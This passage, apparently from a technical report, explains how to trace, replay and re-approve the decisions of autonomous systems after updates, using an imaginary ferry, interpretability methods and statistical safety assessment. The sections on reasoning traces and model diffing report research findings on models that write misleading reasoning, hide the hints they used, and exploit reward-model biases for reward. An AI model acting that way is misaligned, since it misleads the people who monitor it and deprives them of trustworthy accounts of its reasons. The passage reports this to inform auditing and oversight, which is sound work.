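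The full history of 40,000 entries took up 126 to 162 megabytes. Storing only every tenth step reduced this to 15 to 24 megabytes, and averages calculated from the smaller record didn't differ significantly from those in the full one. Storing only every 500th step reduced the record to less than a megabyte, but the averages were no longer reliable.

A record that keeps only some of the steps can be adequate for calculating averages and still miss the decision a reviewer wants to understand. Parra Ullauri also searched for moments when a user switched from one station to the other within three steps, which a record of every tenth step could easily miss. This search checked 42 million combinations in the full history and took from 15 minutes to more than two hours.

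### Why a replay may not match the original

A component's output can depend on more than its latest input. The ferry's tracker stores information about objects from earlier images, so the developer can't replay its decision from one image. To replay a decision by an agent built on a language model, the developer needs all the text the agent received, including the results of its tool calls. The developer also needs the version of the component that made the decision. If the agent uses a model on another company's servers, that company may have withdrawn that version.

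Timing can change the result too. If the detector finishes a few milliseconds late, the planner may use the previous image's results. A replay on an idle office computer might not reproduce the delay, and the planner would then receive different information. The trace should therefore record which result each component used, as the tags in Fey and Drechsler's robot do, and when each result became available.

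Even with identical inputs and software, different hardware may produce slightly different scores. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of an addition can affect the total. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \rightarrow 100 + 0.4 \rightarrow 100$$

$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \rightarrow 100 + 0.8 \rightarrow 101$$

Real computers keep many more digits, but a detector adds up millions of products, and processors that work on many of them at once may add them in different orders. The resulting differences are usually tiny and unlikely to matter for a score of 0.62 when the threshold is 0.60, but they could turn a score of 0.6000001 into 0.5999999. If the trace contains only the turn, a replay without a turn could mean that rounding changed the result or that the developer has loaded the wrong version. If the trace also contains the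 original score, the developer can at least see how much the replay differs.

### Storage, tampering and privacy

Suppose the ferry runs for 12 hours a day and stores ten images per second at 2 megabytes each. The images will take 864 gigabytes a day, or about 26 terabytes in 30 days. If the rest of each trace takes 2 kilobytes, it adds less than one gigabyte a day. The company will therefore be tempted to keep every score but only some of the images, such as those taken just before a turn or a sudden stop.

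This would work for the kayak that the ferry avoided, but not for one it never detected. The ferry would pass that kayak without slowing, and its software would register no unusual event and so wouldn't save the images. The company can reduce this problem by also saving images with scores just below the threshold, giving the supervisor a button that saves the last few minutes, and keeping all images for several days in case someone complains.

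Small machines have less room for records. The memory in Fey and Drechsler's robot held 256 explanations per module in about 2 kilobytes, which covered roughly the last 3,300 cycles of the main module. After that, the tags start again from zero and no longer identify a single event. The memory and its circuits increased the number of logic gates in the controller from 5,692 to 123,572. Fey and Drechsler had not tried to save space, and they expect the extra memory to matter little in a more typical design with microcontrollers. In the ethical black box, new records also overwrite the oldest when the storage is full, so an investigator who arrives late may find that the relevant records are gone.

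The company that operates the ferry may have a strong interest in what the trace contains. Each record in the ethical black box ends with a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, but the draft standard specifies a non-cryptographic method. This can reveal accidental damage, but it offers little protection against someone who alters a record and calculates a new checksum. A stronger method links each record to the one before it:

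$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous record's checksum, and $H$ is a cryptographic function for which nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same result. If someone changes the kayak's score from 0.62 to 0.52, that record's checksum changes, and so do all the later ones. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every checksum, so the ferry should regularly send its latest one to somebody independent, such as the harbour authority. Winikoff suggests separate recording hardware and encryption. None of these methods can detect a false entry that the ferry's own software wrote.

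Data in the ethical black box flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues would also like people to be able to ask a robot why it has just done something, but they acknowledge that the robot would then have to read its own recorder. That would break the one-way flow. A separate program could answer from a copy of the log instead.

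A detailed trace also shows who was swimming in the harbour and when. Blurring faces before storage would protect people's privacy, but the detector may give the blurred image a different score, so the original is better for replay. The company could encrypt the originals, give the keys only to investigators and delete images that nobody needs. In the same Dagstuhl report, Narges Khakpour calls for logging that helps engineers find the cause of suspicious behaviour without leaking confidential information.

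### Records that few people can read

A complete trace can still be useless to most people. Greenyer and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that takes a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because a traffic message reported an accident. The message log would fully explain the detour to an engineer, but it is too detailed for an ordinary driver, who needs only a symbol on the map.

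Klös acknowledges that her records are suitable only for experts in self-adaptive software and leaves converting them into ordinary language for future work. Seven years later, Beyer and colleagues found that most proposals for self-explaining systems were still conceptual, with few practical implementations.

The ferry could generate a sentence for passengers from the trace, such as "Turning to pass behind a kayak". The company should also keep the full trace, because an investigator may need details that the sentence leaves out. In this case, the most important detail could be that the score was only 0.02 above the threshold.

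### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, requires a data storage system for automated driving. It records events such as switching the lane-keeping system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre or a serious failure. Each entry has a date and time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version that was running. They can use these records to establish whether the driver or the lane-keeping system was in control. But the records contain no detection scores or rejected options, so they can't show why a car failed to brake for a pedestrian.

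The automatic logs that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires also record events, including ones that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. Other articles require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Article 12 doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft or marine equipment, which have their own safety legislation, and the Act excludes purely military systems.

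The closest legal equivalent to a decision trace is in the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026. Paragraph 9.10 recommends logs detailed enough to restore a complete record of a ship's operations, including automated decision-making where applicable. Operators should keep the data for at least 30 days and give it to investigators on request. If the logs are on board, the ship should have a means of protecting them during an accident and recovering them afterwards. However, the code doesn't list the entries a log should contain, so a shipowner and an authority could disagree about whether it needs the detector's scores.

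Paragraph 10.5 requires software to be auditable and traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. The requirement helps establish who is accountable, but a manufacturer's name and a version number could satisfy it without showing how the ship reached a decision.

IMO (2026) plans a period of practical experience with the current, non-mandatory code, expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, and intends that version to take effect on 1 January 2032. The code doesn't cover passenger ferries, but their owners could still follow paragraph 9.10.

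Paragraph 10.4, on transparency and explainability, closely follows the "Traceable" principle that the US military adopted in 2020. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies this principle to AI in weapons. Both texts require that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", and both mention auditable methods, data sources and design documentation. The IMO's version refers to "autonomous capabilities" instead of "AI capabilities" and adds that software should be transparent and explainable for all decision-making processes.

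Despite the name of the American principle, neither passage requires a trace of each decision. A developer could largely satisfy both with good manuals, trained staff and clear documentation of the training data. These would help an investigator understand how the ferry's detector was developed, but they wouldn't contain the score of 0.62. Whether autonomous ships must record such details depends on how authorities interpret the logging rules in paragraph 9.10.

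## Tracing a decision through a neural network

Neither the decision trace nor the replay explains how the ferry's new detector got from the image of the kayak to a score of 0.62. Researchers have developed several methods for investigating that step. The value of these methods to a ferry company depends on whether their results are true, arrive soon enough to be useful, and still apply after an update.

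### Which parts of the image mattered

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap.

One method calculates the slope of the score for each pixel, much as training calculates the slope of the loss for each parameter. Another covers part of the image, such as the paddle, and records how far the score falls. A third calculates Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the parts of the image one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each part raises the score.

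These methods can give different answers about the same decision. Suppose a very simple detector measures how clearly it can make out a hull ($h$) and a paddle ($p$), each from 0 to 1, and calculates

$$\text{score} = 0.62 \times \min(1,\ h + p)$$

In this image, $h = 1$ and $p = 0.6$, so the score is 0.62.

| Method | Hull | Paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in score when the part is removed | 0.25 | 0 |
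| Shapley value | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Every number in the table is correct. The slopes are zero because there is more than enough evidence, so a slightly clearer hull or paddle would not change the score. Removing the paddle has no effect because the hull is enough on its own. The Shapley method gives the paddle some credit because the paddle would have raised the score if the hull had been missing. An investigator who used only slopes might wrongly conclude that the detector had ignored both parts.

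The result also depends on what replaces the removed part of the image. A grey patch would look out of place in a harbour, so the detector may react to the patch itself. Painting in water avoids this, but somebody has to decide what the water would have looked like.

Engineers can test a heatmap by covering the pixels it ranks highest and checking that the score falls further than when they cover random ones. They can also replace the network's parameters with random values. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be showing anything the network learned. A heatmap that passes both tests still shows only where the important pixels are. A bright patch at the bow could mean that the detector relied on the shape of the hull or on its reflection in the water.

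Slopes are quick to calculate, so the ferry could store a heatmap with every turn. Exact Shapley values for an image divided into 20 regions would require more than a million runs of the detector, so software estimates them from a sample. After an update, engineers have to recalculate the heatmap with the new detector. The supervisor should be careful with heatmaps, because the ones Schuff and colleagues tested made a program feel more predictable without helping people predict it.

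### A graph of the steps inside

An attribution graph goes further and maps the intermediate steps between input and output. The AI company Anthropic developed the method for its Claude language models. These models have attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of ordinary units, which process it at each word. The units are hard to interpret because many seem to respond to several unrelated things.

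Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the layers of ordinary units. It is built from features, which are units that are inactive most of the time and often correspond to something a person can name. In simplified form, its training minimises

$$L = \lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2 + \lambda \, S$$

Here $y$ is the output of the original layers, $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's approximation of it, $S$ is a penalty that grows with feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

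Putting the transcoder in place of the original layers gives a replacement model. For one particular input, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, and each feature's direct effect on a later one then becomes a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.4 (invented figures), it contributes 0.8 to the "say Austin" feature's input. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so a reviewer can follow them backwards from the answer to the words of the question. Even a short question can produce millions of connections, so software removes the weaker parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a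 factor of ten while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

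The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers also tested the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" features fell, but the features for naming a capital were largely unaffected. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results matched the graph's predictions, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram.

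### How much of a decision the graph explains

The best replacement for a small 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original in only 50% of moderately difficult cases, where the original was right but less than 80% confident. To make the two agree exactly on one input, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms for whatever the transcoder missed, but nobody can interpret these terms. When Claude refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling, the researchers couldn't trace why, because error terms made up almost all of the graph for the scrambled words.

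Because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they can also omit how the model reached an answer. When asked to choose the year World War II ended, the model correctly answered "B". The graph traced this to a feature marking option B as the correct answer, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

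Predictions from the graphs are also more accurate over short distances. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature and measured the effect on another, the effect had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. One layer after a change, its effects in the replacement model resembled those in the original model, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

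Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small part of the model's workings. According to Anthropic, people needed a few hours to understand the result for an input of only tens of words. An investigator could wait that long after a collision, but a supervisor with seconds to act could not.

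The method can now be used beyond text and on models other than Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for models whose parameters are public. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the graphs to models that take images as well as words, although human experts still have to work out the final sequence of steps. A ferry's detector would need its own transcoder, and probably a new one after each retraining. Lindsey and colleagues trained a new transcoder to examine a Claude model that had undergone extra training.

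### Whether people can read the units directly

Engineers would save much of this work if they could interpret the network's own units. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features substantially easier to interpret than units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model's units are as sparse as the features from sparse autoencoders, another common method, and traces decisions through the units themselves. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because sparsity and ease of interpretation are different measures.

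In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that most units have one main meaning, and that researchers had missed this because their tools and descriptions were poor. A well-known unit in an image network, for example, responds to both animal faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects a pointed shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret only 1.7% of the units in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he estimates roughly 90%, counting a unit's positive and negative responses separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes that estimate in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

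If Cammarata is right, engineers could examine a new detector without first training a replacement for it, but they would still have to check whether each unit kept its meaning after the update. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that labels for single units can guarantee a complete understanding, because a unit that looks harmless may act differently in combination with others. This matters for safety because an engineer might correctly label every unit that contributed to the kayak's 0.62 and still not know how those units would combine in fog.

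Labels for features and units also need better tests than whether they sound sensible. The usual summary scores often can't show whether a feature reflects something the network learned, so researchers need comparisons with networks whose parameters are random. Ameisen and colleagues had mislabelled some features even for simple addition, where they could check every case. They thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

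Software can also write the descriptions. The output of earlier tools, including attribution graphs, is still hard to interpret, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns a model's internal activity into text. A fluent description can be wrong, so it also needs to be tested by intervention.

### Reasons that a model writes down

Many language models write a reasoning trace before answering, a text that sets out steps towards the decision and looks like an explanation of it. An agent that runs on such a model can store this text using almost no extra resources, and another program can check it before the agent acts. However, the text may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

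Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example with an attribution graph. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer as 4. In its written reasoning, the model gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed that the model got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning consistently ended at those answers.

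In 2025, Anthropic researchers measured how often this kind of omission happens. They gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates of acknowledgment as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not necessarily complete. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

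Young repeated the test with 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Models acknowledged a hint that gave a professor's opinion in 53.9% of cases, but acknowledged a hint that they had given a certain answer earlier in only 35.5%. The figures also depend on who or what judges the traces. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

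For anyone designing a log, it matters which text the system keeps. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading one:

| | Hint in the answer | No hint in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint in the reasoning trace** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **No hint in the reasoning trace** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A company that kept only the answers would therefore miss more than half of these influences, although the models had written about them. The search was crude, because words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons and a model can refer to a hint without using any of the listed words. But the gap is large, and it can change from one version to the next. The hint appeared only in the reasoning trace in 23.7% of cases with DeepSeek-R1 and in 92.5% with the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, even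 though the later model had the highest rate of acknowledgement in Young's other study. A company that switched from one to the other would have to check whether its logs still contained the reasons it needed.

Some researchers think that reasoning traces are useful for monitoring even if they are incomplete. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who distinguish a trace that exactly matches a model's workings from one that merely contains good clues to dangerous behaviour. If an agent writes that it intends to bypass a test, a monitor can stop it even if the trace leaves other things out, so traces are worth storing and reading. But this doesn't justify treating the absence of a suspicious reason from a trace as evidence that the agent had none, and an investigator who has to establish why the agent acted needs such evidence.

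### Whether stated reasons match the manoeuvre

Developers have begun to use the same kind of model to drive cars. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, presented in 2025, writes a short reason for a manoeuvre and plans the car's path. During training, its developers rewarded the model when the reason and the path agreed. Software converted the planned path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compared these with the actions in the text.

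Comparing a model's written explanation with its action can reveal an obvious contradiction, such as a reason to stop when the car is speeding up, but it can't establish that the stated reason caused the action. Suppose a model controlling a ferry slows it down and writes "Slowing for the kayak ahead". The explanation matches the action, but the model may have slowed the ferry because of a reflection near the kayak.

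An engineer could erase the kayak from the recorded image and run the model again. If the ferry still slows, the kayak was not necessary for the decision. The engineer could also change the written reason to "The way ahead is clear" and see whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, the model may be writing the reason without using it to plan the path. Lanham and colleagues applied this kind of test to Claude models by cutting their reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test for different manoeuvres, and again for each new version of the model.

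### Finding a situation that would have changed the decision

Many self-adaptive systems learn by reinforcement and keep no records. To explain one of their decisions, engineers can search for a similar situation in which the system would have acted differently. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) present EARL, a software library with four methods for producing such counterfactual explanations. They tested it on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, in which a neural network decided how many bikes to move and where. The network based each decision on 38 numbers, including bike counts, the weather and the type of day.

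One method trains a generator on 500,000 recorded steps of the system's operation to alter a real situation into one where the network would choose differently. The other three methods search through sequences of actions in the simulation. One of them, RACCER-Rewind, looks for a different past that would have led to another decision, which an investigator would want to know. Another, RACCER-Advance, looks for future changes that would alter the decision, which would be more useful to an operator.

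All four methods found an explanation for 99% of the 100 situations tested. The generator needed about 16 hours of training but then took less than a millisecond per explanation. But 18% of the situations it generated were impossible, such as a station holding more bikes than it had room for. The search methods produced only possible situations, but took 35 to 191 seconds for each. A ferry supervisor couldn't wait that long, so would need the generator and a filter to remove its impossible situations.

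The explanations were also more complicated than "the ferry would have gone straight on if the kayak had been further away". The method that changed the fewest numbers still altered about 31% of them, or roughly 12 of the 38, and the generator altered more than two thirds. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people found the results useful, but they cite earlier controlled studies in which counterfactual explanations improved people's understanding of an agent. They also say that developers need explanations to check and debug adaptive systems that keep learning in use, citing a user study on such systems by Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023).

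An update can make a counterfactual explanation out of date, as with the advice about the kayaker's lamp. The search methods need no training, so they can work with the new version immediately. The generator learns from the network's own decisions, so developers would have to retrain it. With online learning, the network might change noticeably during the 16 hours of retraining.

### What an update changed inside the network

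When a new version behaves differently, engineers can compare its internals with those of the old one, a method called model diffing. The comparison is fairly direct if the developer only trained the old network a little further, because most units will still function similarly. If the developer retrained the detector from random values, unit 17 in the new network has no particular connection with unit 17 in the old one. In that case, researchers can train a single set of features to describe both networks and look for features that only one of them uses.

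Suppose the ferry's developer finds a feature in the new detector that responds to light glinting on a wet paddle, and no such feature in the old one. That feature might explain the rise in the kayak's score from 0.57 to 0.62. To test this, the developer suppresses the feature and runs the image again. If the score falls back to about 0.57, the feature probably caused the rise. If the score stays at 0.62, the feature didn't cause it.

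Lindsey and colleagues used suppression in this way on the Claude model that had received extra training. Other researchers had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those biases. One feature, which represented the biases, was active in all 100 short questions when formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of them without that format.

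According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. The model had learned to add such verses without being directly trained to. Suppressing the features related to the biases reduced the probability that it would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Another supposed bias favoured chocolate in recipes. But when the model recommended chocolate for soup, most of the influence came through other paths, probably because it had been trained directly to suggest chocolate.

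The researchers knew what the extra training was meant to do, so they knew what to look for. A developer looking for an unintended change doesn't have that guide, and may find thousands of irrelevant differences between two versions. The comparison is more practical once a replay has identified a particular decision that changed, but developers have to repeat it for each new version.

### From behaviour back to the training data

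Training-data attribution estimates which training examples led a network to behave as it does. The basic calculation follows from the update rule. If the program trains on an example $z$, with loss $L_z$ and step size $\eta$, the kayak's score $s$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta s \approx -\eta \sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial w_i} \, \frac{\partial L_z}{\partial w_i}$$

Imagine a detector with only two parameters and a step size of 0.01. For one training image, the slopes of the loss are 2 and −1. The slopes of the kayak's score are −0.5 and 1. The sum is $(-0.5 \times 2) + (1 \times -1) = -2$, so training on that image raised the score by about 0.02. Adding up the effects from every time the program used the image gives an estimate of the image's total contribution.

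A developer could use the result to find mislabelled images or to learn that the detector had seen very few kayaks at dusk. But the calculation needs copies of the parameters from throughout training, and for a large network it involves millions of slopes for every example, so it is a tool for investigations rather than for use during a crossing. The most direct test is to remove the supposedly important images, retrain the detector and see whether the score changes. This test still needs several training runs, because chance differences between runs can also change the score. An estimate for one training run doesn't apply to a detector retrained on different data.

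Knowing what new data will do before an update would be more useful, but people can't reliably predict this by inspecting the data. The slopes in the formula depend on the network's current parameters, which depend on everything it has learned so far. The same image can therefore raise the kayak's score in one training run and lower it in another. A developer could test each batch separately, find nothing alarming, and still produce a worse detector by combining the batches.

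Searching the data for examples of unwanted behaviour can also fail, because a model may develop habits that nobody trained directly, as Claude did with its verses about poems. A ferry company that buys images from several suppliers can't rely on checking each collection, and needs to test the detector trained on all of them.

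## Testing and approving a system again after it changes

A retrained detector may behave differently from the old one in any situation, so the developer has to decide which earlier test results still apply. The rarer the worrying failures are, the more new testing the detector needs. A few hundred images are enough to show that a detector misses one kayak in 50. But road deaths are so rare that a new version of a driverless car can be out of date before it has driven far enough for the developer to show that it is as safe as a human driver.

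### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a car has the same small probability $p$ of a failure, such as a fatal crash, in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving $n$ miles without a failure is then

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than $p$, the car has to drive so far without one that a car with a failure rate of $p$ would manage it only 5% of the time:

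$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless car would therefore need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock (*Driving to Safety*, RAND, 2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

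A larger fleet covers the distance sooner, but only if its software stays the same. Imagine a fleet that drives 20 million miles a month and gets an update every month. Even if a version causes no deaths, the most its record can show is a rate below

$$\frac{3}{20 \text{ million}} = 15 \text{ deaths per 100 million miles}$$

That is nearly 14 times the human rate. The company would have to keep one version and hold back every improvement for almost 14 months to reach 275 million miles.

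The problem is much smaller for more common outcomes. Reported injuries occurred 77 times per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough.

### When old miles still count

Resetting the mile count to zero after every update would be wasteful, since most of the software may be unchanged. But counting all the old miles assumes that the update did no harm, which is what the company needs to show. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) looked for a middle position in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state a few beliefs they can defend and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else.

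Suppose assessors are 90% confident, before any road tests, that version A of a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. They might believe this because a simple, separately verified safety system can stop the car if the neural networks fail. In the worst case, the other 10% represents a car that is only as safe as a human. The odds in favour of the safer car are therefore 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The safer car would almost certainly drive $n$ miles without a death, while the other would do so with probability $e^{-pn}$. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds by $e^{pn}$:

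$$9 \times e^{pn} = 19 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p} \approx 69 \text{ million miles}$$

Strong engineering evidence replaced about 200 million miles of driving. If the assessors had started with only 10% confidence, the car would have needed to drive 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's method requires.

Now the company replaces version A with version B, and the assessors are 99% confident that B is no worse than A. The least favourable combination of beliefs that fits these statements has three parts. In the table, "safe" means 100 times safer than a human driver and "unsafe" means no safer than one.

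| Possibility | Before any driving | After 69 million clean miles with A |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions are safe | 89% | 94% |
| Both versions are unsafe | 10% | 5% |
| A is safe but B is unsafe | 1% | 1% |

A's record makes it less likely that both versions are unsafe, but the update could still have introduced a danger. Confidence in B is just short of 95%, and Zhao and colleagues calculate that about 19 million clean miles with B would raise it to that level. B would need no new miles if the assessors were certain it was no worse than A, but around 170 million if they were only 80% confident.

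That last figure is higher than the 69 million miles A needed, even though the assessment of B also draws on A's record. B needs more miles because the assessors had strong grounds for believing that A met its safety goal, whereas their confidence in B rests only on the comparison with A. An extremely long clean record for A can even increase the number of miles B needs, because such a record fits best with A being exceptionally safe, and B may lack whatever made A exceptional.

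Small doubts also add up over a series of updates. If assessors are 99% confident about each of 12 monthly updates, and their doubts are independent, they can be only about 89% confident that every update was harmless:

$$0.99^{12} \approx 0.89$$

Suppose the 69 million clean miles all came from the first version. With 89% in place of 99%, the latest version would need roughly 125 million new miles under the same formula. Miles driven by the versions in between would reduce this number, but each of those versions also changed.

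Old evidence can lose value even if the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, imagined a car that had driven in a city in winter and would now drive there in summer. Difficult situations made up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so the assessors were 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure could replace only about 120 summer ones. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessors were 84% confident that the car would fail less than once in 1,000 situations. Adding the 1,000 winter situations raised that confidence to 90%, and further winter driving would have added little.

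All these results depend on the confidence that the new version or setting is no worse. A higher average test score is weak evidence for 99% confidence, because an update that improves the average can still cause negative flips in the most dangerous cases. The confidence has to come from knowing what changed and from tests designed around the change.

### A safety record made up of many versions

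Waymo's driverless taxis have the largest published record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. It does not publish a separate result for deaths because the cars have not driven far enough for that result to be statistically significant.

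The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes one unchanged version and no deaths, while Waymo combines nearly all its software and hardware releases. Waymo explains that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and that researchers have long combined different manufacturers' versions of a technology, such as automatic emergency braking, to measure its overall effect. Combining releases is reasonable for Waymo's purpose, which is to measure how its service has affected safety compared with human driving, but it doesn't show whether this month's version is as safe as last month's.

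A bad version could be hard to detect in combined crash figures. Waymo's cars have had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 182 in total, compared with 3.77 per million for human drivers. If one version had driven 20 million of those miles at twice the usual crash rate, it would have added about 13 crashes, and the overall reduction relative to human drivers would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

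Counting crashes separately for each version would help with common outcomes. Waymo (2026) had reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet was driving about 17 million miles a month by summer. At Waymo's average rate, a version in use for one month would have about 11 injury crashes, and human drivers would have about 64 over the same distance. One month would therefore be enough to show that a version still had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not that it was as good as the previous version, because 16 crashes instead of 11 could easily be chance. Even a month without serious injuries would barely be enough to show an improvement on human drivers for that outcome.

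The versions' combined record is evidence about the process that produces them. Waymo tests each release candidate against acceptance criteria before approving it, and uses results from the road to check whether its approval process works. If many good versions have passed the same process, assessors have reason to be fairly confident that the next one will be no worse. But the August 2025 release that made cars drive past stopped school buses also passed that process, so assessors still need to examine each change even when the record is good.

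### From a finished update to a full release

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem. Companies can resolve the remaining uncertainty about their cars' safety only by putting large numbers of them on the road, but that uncertainty makes it hard to justify doing so. The paper proposes basing the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, sound engineering, feedback after release and a good safety culture. Every substantial update brings back a smaller version of the same problem, and developers can limit the risk by releasing the update in stages.

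Suppose the imaginary ferry company now has ten ferries, each making 40 crossings a day, and its developer has finished a new detector. The developer starts by writing a version record, which lists everything that could affect a ferry's behaviour: the detector's parameters, the training data, the settings, the other software and the hardware. Each decision trace then identifies the version that produced it. Without that link, the company can't tell later which crossings count as evidence about which detector.

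The detail in the traces matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when software failed but not how. For a car's safety monitor, such records don't distinguish false alarms from missed ones. They found that assessments based on these records could be dangerously optimistic, even if the assessors tried to use the data cautiously. A ferry company that counted only "detector errors" could make the same mistake, since detecting a kayak that isn't there usually causes a needless turn, while missing a real one can cause a collision.

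**Change analysis.** The developer next works out which parts of the ferry the new detector could affect. The tracker's code has not changed, but its threshold suits the old detector's scores, so its old tests may no longer apply. The motor controller still receives the same kinds of commands, so its old tests probably still apply. This analysis helps assessors decide how confident to be that the new version is no worse than the old one.

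**Regression tests** repeat old tests to check that the update hasn't damaged anything that used to work. The developer includes every past incident in the tests and compares the two versions case by case to find negative flips. If the new detector finds the kayak in all of 1,000 recorded encounters, the developer can use the $3/p$ rule to conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.3% of kayaks in encounters like those. This only works the first time the detector is tested on those recordings. If it misses five kayaks and the developer adjusts it until it finds all 1,000, the final score shows little about new kayaks, because the developer has fitted the detector to the test. The company should therefore keep some recordings that the developer never sees.

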